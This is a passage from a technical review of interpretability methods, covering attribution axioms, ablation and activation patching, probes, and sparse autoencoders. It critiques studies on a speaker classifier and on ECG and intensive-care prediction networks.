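Later work has tended to change the requirements for attribution instead of disputing the proof. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that it is too restrictive to require completeness and a score of zero for any input with no effect. It shows that, combined with linearity and a continuity condition, these requirements force every method to equal the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder bounded by the function's curvature. The methods must therefore almost agree on nearly linear functions, whereas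 Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples depend on functions with sharp bends.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They define scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then obtain the scores for a whole network by adding such functions. In their simplest version, an input's score is the network's output averaged over all values of the other inputs. Since $u$ and $v$ each have only one input, the score is the output, which is again 3 for both. Giving up completeness avoids the theorem but does not by itself answer the user's question.

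Sarpong and Commey's proposal to report the assumptions with every map would help users interpret the map. A user who knows that the baseline was 0 can read the 3 as a total change, not a slope. But the reported assumptions would still not show whether the network computed $u$ or $v$.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result about strongly correlated inputs, which neighbouring time points usually are. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated group, so no ranking of the inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. The paper proposes averaging the attributions of many models, which makes the scores more stable but gives up the ranking within each correlated group. If a hospital uses only one of those models, the average could hide the inputs that model relies on.

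## Activation patching, and what it showed in a speaker classifier

Ablation and activation patching overwrite a component's activation while the network is running, then measure how much the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value, the run it comes from and how the output is measured, much as an occlusion map depends on its baseline.

### Ablation

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which can make a useless component look important. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every input and the next layer subtracts 5. The unit carries no information about the series, yet setting it to zero shifts the next layer's input by 5 and may change the answer. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over the dataset, which is also 5, and correctly shows no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly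 more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

An average activation can also be a value that never occurs in practice. If a unit outputs 0 for half of all series and 10 for the rest, its average is 5, which the later layers never learned to handle. Resample ablation instead uses the component's activation from a run on another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, favours this method because it changes the distribution of the data less. The patched network may still contain a combination of activations that no single input would produce.

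Researchers have not agreed on one procedure. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* that some studies add random noise to a component's values while others replace them with zeros. The "importance" of a component can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen second input. Suppose a network correctly classifies one ECG as atrial fibrillation and classifies another as normal. We run the network on the atrial fibrillation recording, the donor, and store its activations. We then run it on the normal recording, the recipient, and record the output. Finally, we run the recipient again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one and compute the rest of the network from there. If the output moves towards atrial fibrillation, the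 copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two recordings.

Researchers usually call the run that shows the behaviour of interest clean and the other one corrupt. Copying from clean to corrupt is denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from corrupt to clean is noising, and it tests whether the component's original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not mirror images. They use logic gates to show why. Let two units both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run, and let a later unit combine them:

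| The later unit needs | Clean run | Corrupt run | Corrupt run with one clean unit | Clean run with one corrupt unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When a later unit needs both of two earlier units, denoising only one of them has no effect, so an experimenter who tried only denoising would miss them, but noising either one does have an effect. When either earlier unit is enough, denoising one has an effect and noising one does not. *How to think about activation patching* describes a common version of this second case, in which many attention heads carry the same information. Patching any one of them can restore the answer, even though the network does not depend on any single one.

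The labels are easy to mix up. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* links sufficiency to copying corrupt activations into a clean run, while Heimersheim and Nanda link it to copying clean activations into a corrupt run, so it helps to check which run supplied the activation.

A successful denoising patch also gives little information about what the patched component itself computes, because the copied activation contains the results of all earlier processing of the clean input in the donor run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer recognises the pair. Restoring the unit alone brings back the answer, even though the unit depends on the head. Researchers find such dependencies with path patching, which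 lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

### Input pairs and measures

Activation patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Given "The Colosseum is in", a language model should answer "Rome". According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian locates those that track the language. Neither pair would reveal a component that recognises statements about places, because both sentences in each pair are about a place. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow differences to search for components and a wide range of inputs to confirm a proposed set. The conclusions apply only to the kinds of input tested.

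Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of making the corrupt input. One swaps a key word for a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent the word. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, the peak effect of patching GPT-2 XL's MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

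Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that did not occur in training. Some heads in a smaller GPT-2 model pick out the right name in a sentence, normally giving it an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, these heads divided their attention almost evenly between the right name (0.26) and a wrong one (0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that steer them brought back only half of the model's original preference for the right name after noise, but all of it after a word swap. Zhang and Nanda recommend using word swaps instead of noise wherever possible.

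That preference is a logit difference. A logit is a class score before softmax, and the difference $L$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Both papers, which share an author, recommend this measure over a change in probability. Components of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, so a component can easily raise a logit by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, raises a probability $P$ of 0.10 to 0.45, but raises 0.90 only to 0.985.

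Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of 0.03 on the corrupt input, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to hurt performance scored −0.022, within the normal spread of scores, though the logit difference did detect it.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when a patch merely lowers the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the individual logits and computing several measures, which takes little extra computation. All this advice comes from work on language models, and Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising. But the point about probability also applies to time series classifiers, because they use the same softmax function.

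### Pairs of recordings

In text, an experimenter can swap one word and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Time series have no such units of meaning, which makes contrasting pairs harder to create, as Kalnare (2025) notes in *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, the bachelor's thesis behind the paper by Kalnāre and colleagues. Two ECGs with the same diagnosis can differ in heart rate, amplitude and noise, and therefore in nearly every value. The effect of a patch between them could come from any of these differences.

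Positions in two time series may not correspond either. The landmark comes at the same place in "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", but at time point 21, one ECG may be in the middle of a spike while another is between two beats. A patch at that point would combine different phases of the heartbeat.

An experimenter could instead edit a single recording, for example by lengthening one pulse. The two versions then differ only by that edit, but the experimenter has to guess which property matters, and the edited series must still resemble real data.

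Kalnāre and colleagues chose natural pairs of recordings from the same class. The network gives the true class a probability above 0.95 for the clean recording and below 0.50 for the corrupt one. The researchers argue that sharing a class keeps the recordings similar, so a patch mainly reveals differences in how the network reached its decision. However, two utterances by one speaker can still differ in length, timing and pronunciation.

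### Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights seem to offer a shortcut, because anyone can read them off without intervening. Let $A_{i,t}$ be the weight that a head gives to position $t$ when it computes its output for position $i$. Kalnāre and colleagues average the weights over all $T$ output positions to get a score for each position:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,t}$$

A position with a large attention weight does not necessarily contribute much to the head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from that position. If two positions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their vectors are the single numbers 0.1 and 5, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with the smaller weight contributes more than five times as much.

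Later layers may also make little use of what a head produces. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when ablated. Similarly, Kadem and Zheng describe language experiments in which very different attention weights led to the same predictions.

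Beyond the first layer, a position no longer stands for one measurement, because it contains information from other positions. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, mention this problem and add that a transformer has many attention matrices, with no clear way to combine them. They still used attention to simplify single-channel series while keeping performance similar to the original model's. Attention can evidently help find informative parts of a series, but determining whether a particular head affected a particular prediction requires an intervention.

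### A misclassified speaker

Kalnāre and colleagues made such interventions in the speaker classifier described earlier. The JapaneseVowels dataset it uses contains short utterances by nine men, each represented by 12 channels of coefficients computed from the sound. After training on 270 utterances, the network correctly classified all but nine of the 370 test utterances (97.57%).

One of the errors was recording 44. It belongs to speaker 2, but the network attributed it to speaker 3 and gave speaker 2 a probability of only 0.107. The donor was recording 33, also from speaker 2, which the network classified correctly with a probability of 1.00. The researchers used denoising only, and their measure was the change in the probability of the true class:

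$$\Delta P = P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

They started by copying all eight heads of a layer at once. Doing this for the first layer (layer 0) raised the probability of speaker 2 by 0.89, to nearly 1. Layers 1 and 2 had progressively smaller effects.

They then copied one head at a time. Head 6 in layer 0 had the largest effect, raising the probability by 0.68, to 0.787. The paper's text also gives final probabilities above 0.78 for heads 0, 4, 5 and 7, but its heat map supports this only for head 6. The thesis claims only that copying any one of the five heads restored the correct classification. Heads in the later layers typically added less than 0.20.

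The researchers interpret this as a "sparse internal circuit" in which a few heads do most of the computation, but the network may instead be redundant. The effects of the eight heads in layer 0 add up to about 3.4, nearly four times the effect of the whole layer. The probability starts at 0.107 and can rise by at most 0.893, so the heads' effects must overlap heavily. If five heads can each restore the answer, the network might not depend on head 6 at all. Noising could test whether it does, by copying head 6's activations from recording 44 into recording 33.

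In their finest patches, Kalnāre and colleagues replaced head 6's output at one time point at a time. About half of the 25 time points had an effect below 0.01, and time points 6 and 8 had slightly negative effects. Time points 1, 16, 21 and 23 each had an effect above 0.05. The individual effects add up to 0.43, compared with 0.68 for patching the whole head, and they attribute the gap to nonlinear synergies between time points.

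The choice of measure could explain the gap without any synergy. Near a probability of 0.107, a gain of 0.01 adds about 0.10 to the log-odds. The largest single gain, 0.064, adds 0.54, or about 0.085 for each 0.01. At that rate, effects totalling 0.43 are worth at least 3.6 or so in log-odds. Patching the whole head raises the log-odds from −2.12 to 1.31, a gain of 3.43, so on this scale there is no shortfall to explain. The comparison between head 6 and its layer changes as well. In probability, head 6 appears to account for three quarters of the layer's effect, but in log-odds it accounts for no more than half. (These log-odds compare speaker 2 with the other eight speakers together, so they only approximate a logit difference.)

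The attention weights of head 6 were highest at a few time points, mostly near the end of the recording. This agrees with the patching effects at time points 21 and 23 but not with those at 1 and 16. The two results can differ because the averaged attention weight at a time point measures how much the head takes from that point, whereas a patch replaces the head's output at that point. The output at time point 21, for example, can depend on the whole recording. The three convolutional layers before the first head also mix each time point with up to four neighbours on either side.

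### Combined patches

With three layers, eight heads and 25 time points, there are 600 possible single patches. Kalnāre and colleagues ranked them by their effects and applied the best one, then the best two, and so on up to ten. They list the individual effects of the first five:

| Patches applied | Patch added | Its effect alone | Sum of effects alone | Joint effect | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
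| 1 | Layer 0, head 7, time 21 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.234 |
| 2 | Layer 1, head 7, time 21 | 0.087 | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.279 |
| 3 | Layer 2, head 7, time 22 | 0.081 | 0.295 | 0.206 | 0.313 |
| 4 | Layer 0, head 6, time 16 | 0.064 | 0.359 | 0.306 | 0.413 |
| 5 | Layer 0, head 3, time 17 | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.540 |
| 6 | | | | 0.371 | 0.478 |
| 7 | | | | 0.450 | 0.558 |
| 8 | | | | 0.484 | 0.591 |
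| 9 | | | | 0.577 | 0.684 |
| 10 | | | | 0.638 | 0.745 |

The sixth patch lowered the probability from 0.540 to 0.478, although it was among the most helpful when applied alone. Kalnāre and colleagues conclude that patches can become redundant or conflict when combined. Ranking patches by their individual effects is therefore an unreliable way to choose the best set.

With five patches, the separate effects add up to 3.36 in log-odds, but the joint effect is only 2.28. If the patches had been independent on that scale, they would have raised the probability to 0.78 instead of 0.54. The effects on probability are again misleading, because the joint effect of 0.432 almost equals the sum of 0.421. Overlap is plausible because the first three patches are in successive layers at almost the same time point, and the later heads may already receive part of what the first patch restores. Zhang and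 Nanda usually found the opposite in GPT-2 XL. When they patched several neighbouring MLP layers together, the highest effect was typically at least 20% above the sum of the separate effects.

### The causal graph

Kalnāre and colleagues drew their results as a graph with three rows, for the time points, the heads and the classes. Each patch adds an arrow from a time point to a head and another from that head to the true class. In the version with the five strongest patches, both arrows show the effect of the same patch. A larger version includes every head that added at least 0.10 when completely replaced, and every time point that added at least 0.01 through one of those heads. It contains 15 of the network's 24 heads, including all eight in layer 0, so it gives little support for a sparse circuit.

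The experiments did not trace a route from the input through the heads to the answer, although the arrows suggest one. The researchers patched each head's output at a time point, not the measurements at that time point, so an arrow from time 21 does not mean that the sound at time 21 mattered. The graph also has no arrows between heads, so it leaves out part of the mechanism. Showing that layer 0 influences the answer through layer 1 would require path patching.

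The researchers call the five-patch version a "minimal causal circuit". The five patches together did raise the probability above 0.5, but the researchers did not test whether a smaller set could do the same, and they leave the search for minimal sets to future work. The three strongest patches all involve head 7, and the thesis suggests that the last head in each layer may have a special role. The shared head number is probably a coincidence, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

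Time points 21 to 24 have the most arrows in the larger graph, possibly because of how the data were prepared. Kalnare reports that the original utterances last between 7 and 29 time points and that the software pads or cuts them all to 25. The last time points of a short utterance are padding, so a patch there could carry information about the utterance's length instead of how the vowel sounded. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

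### Other pairs

An appendix to the paper repeats most of the analysis with recording 123 as donor and recording 114 as recipient. Both belong to speaker 3, but the network attributed recording 114 to speaker 8 and gave speaker 3 a probability of 0.185. Layer 0 again had the largest effect, 0.67, but layer 2 added more (0.55) than layer 1 (0.41), so the effects did not decline steadily with depth this time.

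Among the individual heads, head 3 now had the largest effect, 0.19, followed by head 6 with 0.15. Patching a single head never raised the probability above 0.38, whereas patching any one of five heads had been enough to correct recording 44. Two of those five, heads 0 and 5, lowered the probability here, by 0.08 and 0.09.

The thesis adds a third pair, with recording 58 as donor and recording 31 as recipient, both from speaker 2. Ten patches raised the probability from 0.114 to 0.965, and each one increased it, so the drop at the sixth patch in the first pair is not a general pattern. The strongest single patch was head 4 in layer 0 at time point 24, with an effect of 0.225. The first pair came from the same speaker, but its strongest patch was head 7 at time point 21.

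Kalnare says an online repository has results for more pairs and datasets. In the published results, the first layer is repeatedly important, but particular heads don't play consistent roles. A user therefore could not conclude that head 6 identifies speaker 2, or that an engineer should repair head 6 to prevent similar errors.

### Repairing a fault or importing an answer

The donor also makes the large effect of layer 0 hard to interpret. Replacing the whole input of recording 44 with recording 33 would have raised the probability of speaker 2 by 0.893 without showing why the network misclassified recording 44. Copying all the heads in layer 0 raised it by almost as much. This patch does not replace the recording completely, because recording 44's own values still reach the later layers through the residual connection. But it does bring in everything that the eight heads extracted from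 recording 33, a very clear example of speaker 2.

There are at least two explanations for the result. Head 6 may have malfunctioned on recording 44 and passed incorrect information to the rest of the network, in which case the patch repaired a fault. Or recording 44 may have sounded like speaker 3, and head 6 passed on this evidence correctly until the patch replaced it with evidence from another recording. A patch can carry over a class from another input even when there is no error to repair, as happened when Cirillo and colleagues changed their sound classifier's prediction from rain to vacuum cleaner.

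Other replacements for head 6 would help to separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If the patch imports the donor's class | If head 6 misleads the network on recording 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace head 6 in recording 44 with its average activation | Speaker 2 stays unlikely | Speaker 2 becomes more likely |
| Copy head 6 from speaker 5 into recording 44 | Speaker 5 becomes more likely | Speaker 2 becomes more likely |
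| Copy head 6 from recording 33 into a correctly classified recording of speaker 3 | Speaker 2 becomes more likely | Speaker 3 stays likely |

The outcomes may be mixed, since a patch can remove misleading evidence and supply new evidence at the same time. Even then, the size of each change would be more informative than a single rise in the probability of speaker 2.

Other clear recordings of speaker 2 should also serve as donors, to test whether the effect depends on something peculiar to recording 33. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) ran a similar check, using donor sequences from both the same context and a different one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compared its chosen heads with the same number of random heads, and its matched donor with one that followed the same rule but contained different symbols. It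 attributed an effect to the chosen heads only if the matched patch did better than both controls.

The number of recipients matters too. *PatchLens* (2026) describes testing many layers, positions and input pairs as normal practice. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), a study of small transformers that do arithmetic, typically used 200 to 400 pairs per patched position and averaged the results over five training runs. The speaker classifier made only nine errors on the test set, so researchers could examine all of them. Patching each of the 24 heads from 30 donors into nine recipients would take 6,480 runs of a small network.

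### Limitations the researchers acknowledge

Kalnāre and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say they have not fully reverse-engineered the network. They patched only attention heads, leaving out the MLP blocks, residual connections, position vectors and individual units. Those parts can matter a great deal. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, patching only the connection that bypasses attention recovered 0.469 of the difference between donor and recipient.

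The researchers also say that choosing pairs and interpreting the results takes considerable manual work and expertise. Peaks and periodic patterns have no obvious meaning in the way that words do, and the patterns found may be peculiar to one dataset. The interactions between patches make it hard to isolate the effect of any one component. They propose testing more pairs, datasets and components, and developing measures beyond $\Delta P$. (They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the first layer's MLP outputs, but did not intervene on its latents.)

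They also propose correcting errors automatically by patching important components while the network is in use. Their present method could not do this, because they chose recording 33 as the donor after learning that recording 44 belonged to speaker 2. For a new recording, nobody would know which speaker should supply the donor, and if patches carry over the donor's class, a wrong choice could create an error.

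The study also did not compute an attribution map for any of its pairs. The thesis compares patching with SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, only in a table of general properties, where it calls them correlational and patching causal. It does suggest using SHAP to select time points for patching. A direct comparison could use occlusion with recording 33 as the baseline, replacing the measurements of recording 44 with those of recording 33 one time point at a time. This would take only 25 runs. If time points 1, 16, 21 and 23 also had the largest effects in that test, patching head 6 would have added little to what an attribution map could show about when the important evidence occurs.

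## Features read from inside heart, hospital and forecasting networks

Activation patching can locate components that affect an answer, but it doesn't show what those components represent. To begin studying this in their speaker classifier, Kalnāre and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. Latent 15 was active for the waveform of one speaker, but the researchers did not intervene on it, so it is unknown whether the rest of the network uses it to identify that speaker.

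Other researchers have since extracted hundreds of named features from networks that process ECGs and hospital records. Many of the names make medical sense. It is harder to show that the networks rely on these features, and that the features are not artifacts of one training run of the autoencoder.

### Probes and unused information

An older way to look for a property inside a network is a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the network's activations. For a yes-or-no property such as atrial fibrillation, a linear probe computes the probability

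$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(w \cdot h + b)\big)}$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters. The network stays fixed while training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if recording $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The first term penalises confident wrong predictions and the second discourages large weights. Researchers usually keep probes this simple because a more powerful probe could compute the property itself, even from activations where the network had computed little of it.

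Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained similar linear probes on CSFM, a general-purpose ECG transformer with six layers. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recording with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is chance). For atrial fibrillation, AUROC rose from 0.819 in the first layer to 0.973 in the last, and for a prolonged PR interval, a delay between two waves of the heartbeat, it rose from 0.747 to 0.957. The later layers cannot contain more information about the heartbeat than the ECG itself, but they arrange it so that a weighted sum can read it more accurately.

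A property can be perfectly decodable without affecting the output. Network A from the two-point example has one unit for rises and one for falls, and outputs the sum of their activations. A rise of 2 gives the activations (2, 0) and a fall of 2 gives (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores these as 2 and −2, so it always recovers the direction of the change. But the network outputs 2 in both cases, so replacing (2, 0) with (0, 2) reverses the probe's answer without changing the output.

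The output depends only on the size of the change, but a careless intervention could suggest that the network uses direction too. Setting the unit for rises to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0 because it removes the size of the change along with its direction. To test whether a network uses a property, an experimenter has to change that property and keep the others fixed.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

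A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can only find properties that someone has thought of and labelled. The motivation for using one is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has units by giving each pattern its own direction in the space of activations.

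For example, two units can represent three patterns with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first unit changes with all three patterns, so its value alone doesn't show which pattern is present. But an autoencoder with three latents, one per direction, can take the dot product of the activations with each direction and set negative results to zero. If the second pattern is present with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73) and the latents are (0, 2, 0), which identifies the pattern and its strength.

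In general, for a vector of activations $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The encoder $W_e$ produces one number for each latent, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions $d_j$, each multiplied by its latent's value $z_j$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. *CADENCE* and several related studies use BatchTopK, a variant that keeps $k$ latents per input on average over a batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

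The reconstruction is rarely exact. If the first two patterns in the example both occur with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The simple encoder gives each latent a value of 0.5, so the reconstruction is half the correct size. This encoder therefore has trouble with patterns that often occur together. A trained dictionary also leaves some of $x$ unexplained.

The autoencoder's training objective also doesn't include the class score. The autoencoder learns latents for whatever helps reconstruct the activations, including information that later layers never use. So a latent, like a probe, doesn't show that the network uses the information it represents, and testing that requires intervening on the latent.

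### Heartbeats in the dictionary

Duan and colleagues cut each ten-second ECG into tenth-of-a-second pieces on each of the twelve leads. CSFM represents each of these 1,200 pieces as a vector of 768 numbers. To build their dictionary, they sampled about nine million of these vectors from 150,000 ECGs and trained an SAE with 8,192 latents, of which 128 are active on average. They then looked for latents whose highest activation during a recording predicted a diagnosis or a measurement.

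Some latents are easy to interpret when displayed over the trace. One is active during a premature ventricular contraction, an early and unusually wide beat, but not during the normal beats around it. It separates recordings with and without such beats with an AUROC of 0.90. Another is active on the long flat stretches between beats in a slow heart rhythm, with an AUROC of 0.98. Others respond to the irregular baseline of atrial fibrillation, the sharp spike from a pacemaker, or one segment of every beat. Patterns like these are hard to express as a score for each time point.

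The dictionary did less well with other conditions. For an enlarged left ventricle, the best latent in the last layer reached only 0.68, although a probe that combined all the latents reached 0.88. The latents together contained the information, but no single latent represented the condition well.

Duan and colleagues named latents in bulk by giving a language model the recordings on which each latent was most active and asking for a description. They then had the model predict the latent's activation on new recordings from the description alone. For 1,000 randomly chosen latents, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.65. This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds right. But the researchers drew the sample from 2,991 latents that had passed an interpretability filter, about 37% of the dictionary, so the result is little evidence about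 the other 63%.

They also compared latents with CSFM's own 768 dimensions. In the last layer, the best latent for each diagnosis had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best dimension. Part of this gap may arise because they had 8,192 latents to choose from but only 768 dimensions, and used the same test recordings to pick the best one and to score it. They had also chosen the dictionary size partly because it produced the most latents specific to one diagnosis.

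The comparison of probes has a similar problem. Probes on the latents did slightly better than probes on the original activations, with an average AUROC of 0.946 against 0.929 for diagnoses. However, the latent probes used each latent's maximum over the recording, while the probes on the original activations used averages. Duan and colleagues chose the maximum because averaging dilutes brief events such as a single early beat, but this dilution would also put the original activations at a disadvantage. Probes on the maximum of the original activations would show how much of the gain comes from the dictionary.

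### An ablation whose result follows from its design

Unlike Kalnāre and colleagues, Duan and colleagues intervened on their latents. They trained linear predictors on the average activations of CSFM's last layer to predict left bundle branch block (a conduction disorder), a wide QRS complex (the central spike of the heartbeat), age, and death within a year. For each target, they used Integrated Gradients to find the latent that contributed most to the predictor's score. Reducing that latent to zero in 80 recordings lowered the score by 0.62 for the conduction disorder, 0.40 for the wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for mortality. Doing the same to a random latent or a latent for atrial fibrillation had no effect.

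This looks like strong causal evidence, but both the decoder and the predictor are linear. If the predictor has weights $w$ and the latent has an average value $\bar{z}_j$, removing the latent changes the score by exactly

$$-\bar{z}_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$$

The researchers chose the target latent because this contribution was large. They chose the atrial fibrillation latent as a control because its direction was orthogonal to the predictor's weights, which makes $w \cdot d_j$ zero. The attribution was therefore enough to predict which latent would lower the score, without running the experiment.

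The atrial fibrillation latent is an example of information that is decodable but unused, since it encodes a heart rhythm well, yet a predictor for another target can make no use of it. But the researchers added the four predictors to CSFM and trained them afterwards, so the ablation only shows which last-layer latents these predictors use. Testing how CSFM's own layers use a latent would require changing one in an earlier layer and running the rest of the network.

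### The same measurements with a different result

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026), a benchmark with the same first author, compares latents with native dimensions more strictly. It uses 450 autoencoders in total, trained on CSFM and five other ECG networks, with five depths, five dictionary sizes from 768 to 24,576 latents, and three random seeds for each network. All of them keep 96 latents active on average, so a difference between networks can't come from giving one a larger dictionary.

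The main test is how well a single latent tracks each of 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration. The ECGs come from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings. Duan picked the best latent for each measurement on 4,096 training recordings, then computed its correlation with that measurement on 3,325 recordings from other patients.

In all six networks, the best native dimension tracked the measurements better than the best latent. These are the average absolute correlations over five depths, for dictionaries of 6,144 latents:

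| Network | One native dimension | One latent | One random direction | Probe on all dimensions | Probe on all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 | 0.764 | 0.677 |
| CSFM | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 | 0.651 | 0.536 |
| ECG-FM | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.726 | 0.645 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 | 0.665 | 0.565 |
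| ST-MEM | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.725 | 0.615 |

The latents did worse than the native dimensions, even though there were eight times as many latents to choose from. They beat random directions, but random directions achieved between 71% and 87% of the latents' correlation. The last two columns show that the dictionaries also lost some of the information about the measurements. For CSFM, a linear probe had a correlation of 0.651 on all the native dimensions and 0.536 on all the latents.

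This seems to contradict *CADENCE*, which also tested CSFM on 49 measurements from PTB-XL and found that latents outperformed native dimensions in all five groups. The two studies differ in how they chose the best latent and trained the dictionaries. *CADENCE* decomposed short pieces of the recording and took the maximum of each latent, whereas *ECG-InterpBench* counts active latents per recording, which suggests that it decomposed a summary of the whole ECG. Any of these differences could reverse the result. Whether latents are cleaner than units therefore depends on the procedure, even for one network and one dataset.

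Latents had a clearer advantage when Duan used them to edit activations. For each measurement, the benchmark changed either five latents or five native dimensions until a linear readout of that measurement had moved by the same amount in both cases, then recorded how far the readouts of unrelated measurements moved. In CSFM, this unintended movement was 2.13 times the intended movement with native dimensions and 0.94 times with latents. Latents caused less unintended movement in all five networks that qualified for the test, though only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each. As in *CADENCE*, the readouts were added to the networks.

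### Would another training run find latent 15?

An autoencoder starts from random parameters, so training it twice gives two dictionaries. If they contain the same latents in a different order, a researcher can match them and treat a latent as a property of the network. Otherwise, a latent such as "latent 15" may be the product of one of many possible ways to divide up the same activations.

*ECG-InterpBench* tested this by taking up to 256 of the most active latents from each run and pairing them so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. Agreement was the cosine between paired directions minus the value for random pairs. On a second dataset of 100,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, the average agreement for each of the six networks was between 0.29 and 0.38. The spaces spanned by the selected latents overlapped much more, with scores between 0.70 and 0.78.

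The runs agreed fairly well on which part of the activation space matters but not on how to divide it into latents. Duan concludes that the subspace is a more stable unit for interpretation than the single latent. The low agreement between single latents may be partly due to the limit of 256, since a latent's counterpart in the other run could exist but be less active. Still, a researcher who names a latent from one run should check whether another run also produces it.

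A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. On PTB-XL, the share of dead (never active) latents rose from 2% with 768 latents to 60% with 24,576, while reconstruction became slightly worse. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee latents with medical meaning. Averaged over dictionary sizes, HuBERT-ECG had the best reconstruction of the six networks, but its latents were among the worst at tracking the 49 measurements.

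### Clinical concepts with variables and time windows

Hospital records are harder to describe than ECGs because staff measure over a hundred variables at irregular times. Yeo and colleagues designed the Temporal Island SAE for such data and trained it on networks that use the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than seven days. Their data came from MIMIC-III (28,626 stays, 135 variables) and MIMIC-IV (46,140 stays, 132 variables).

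The method first arranges the network's activations in a grid with one vector $h_{t,v}$ for each hour $t$ and variable $v$. Each of the 1,280 latents has a list of weights $w_{k,v}$ that is zero for all but a few variables. Its activation at hour $t$ is

$$A_k(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v o_{t,v}\, w_{k,v}\, (h_{t,v} \cdot d_k) + b_k\Big)$$

where $o_{t,v}$ is 1 if the record contains a measurement in that cell and 0 otherwise. A small convolutional network then places up to four time windows, or islands, on this activation. A window with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ has the bell shape

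$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For example, a window centred on hour 20 with a width of three hours keeps all of the activation at hour 20, 61% of it at hour 23 and about 1% at hour 29. The method keeps the 128 strongest windows for each patient and rebuilds the grid from only the activation inside them, using up to three variables per latent.

None of this training involves the prediction, so a second small network, the selector, learns which windows matter to the prediction. It is trained to choose a set of windows that reproduces the original prediction and whose removal would weaken it. This separates what the original network represents from what it uses to make the prediction, a distinction most dictionaries don't make.

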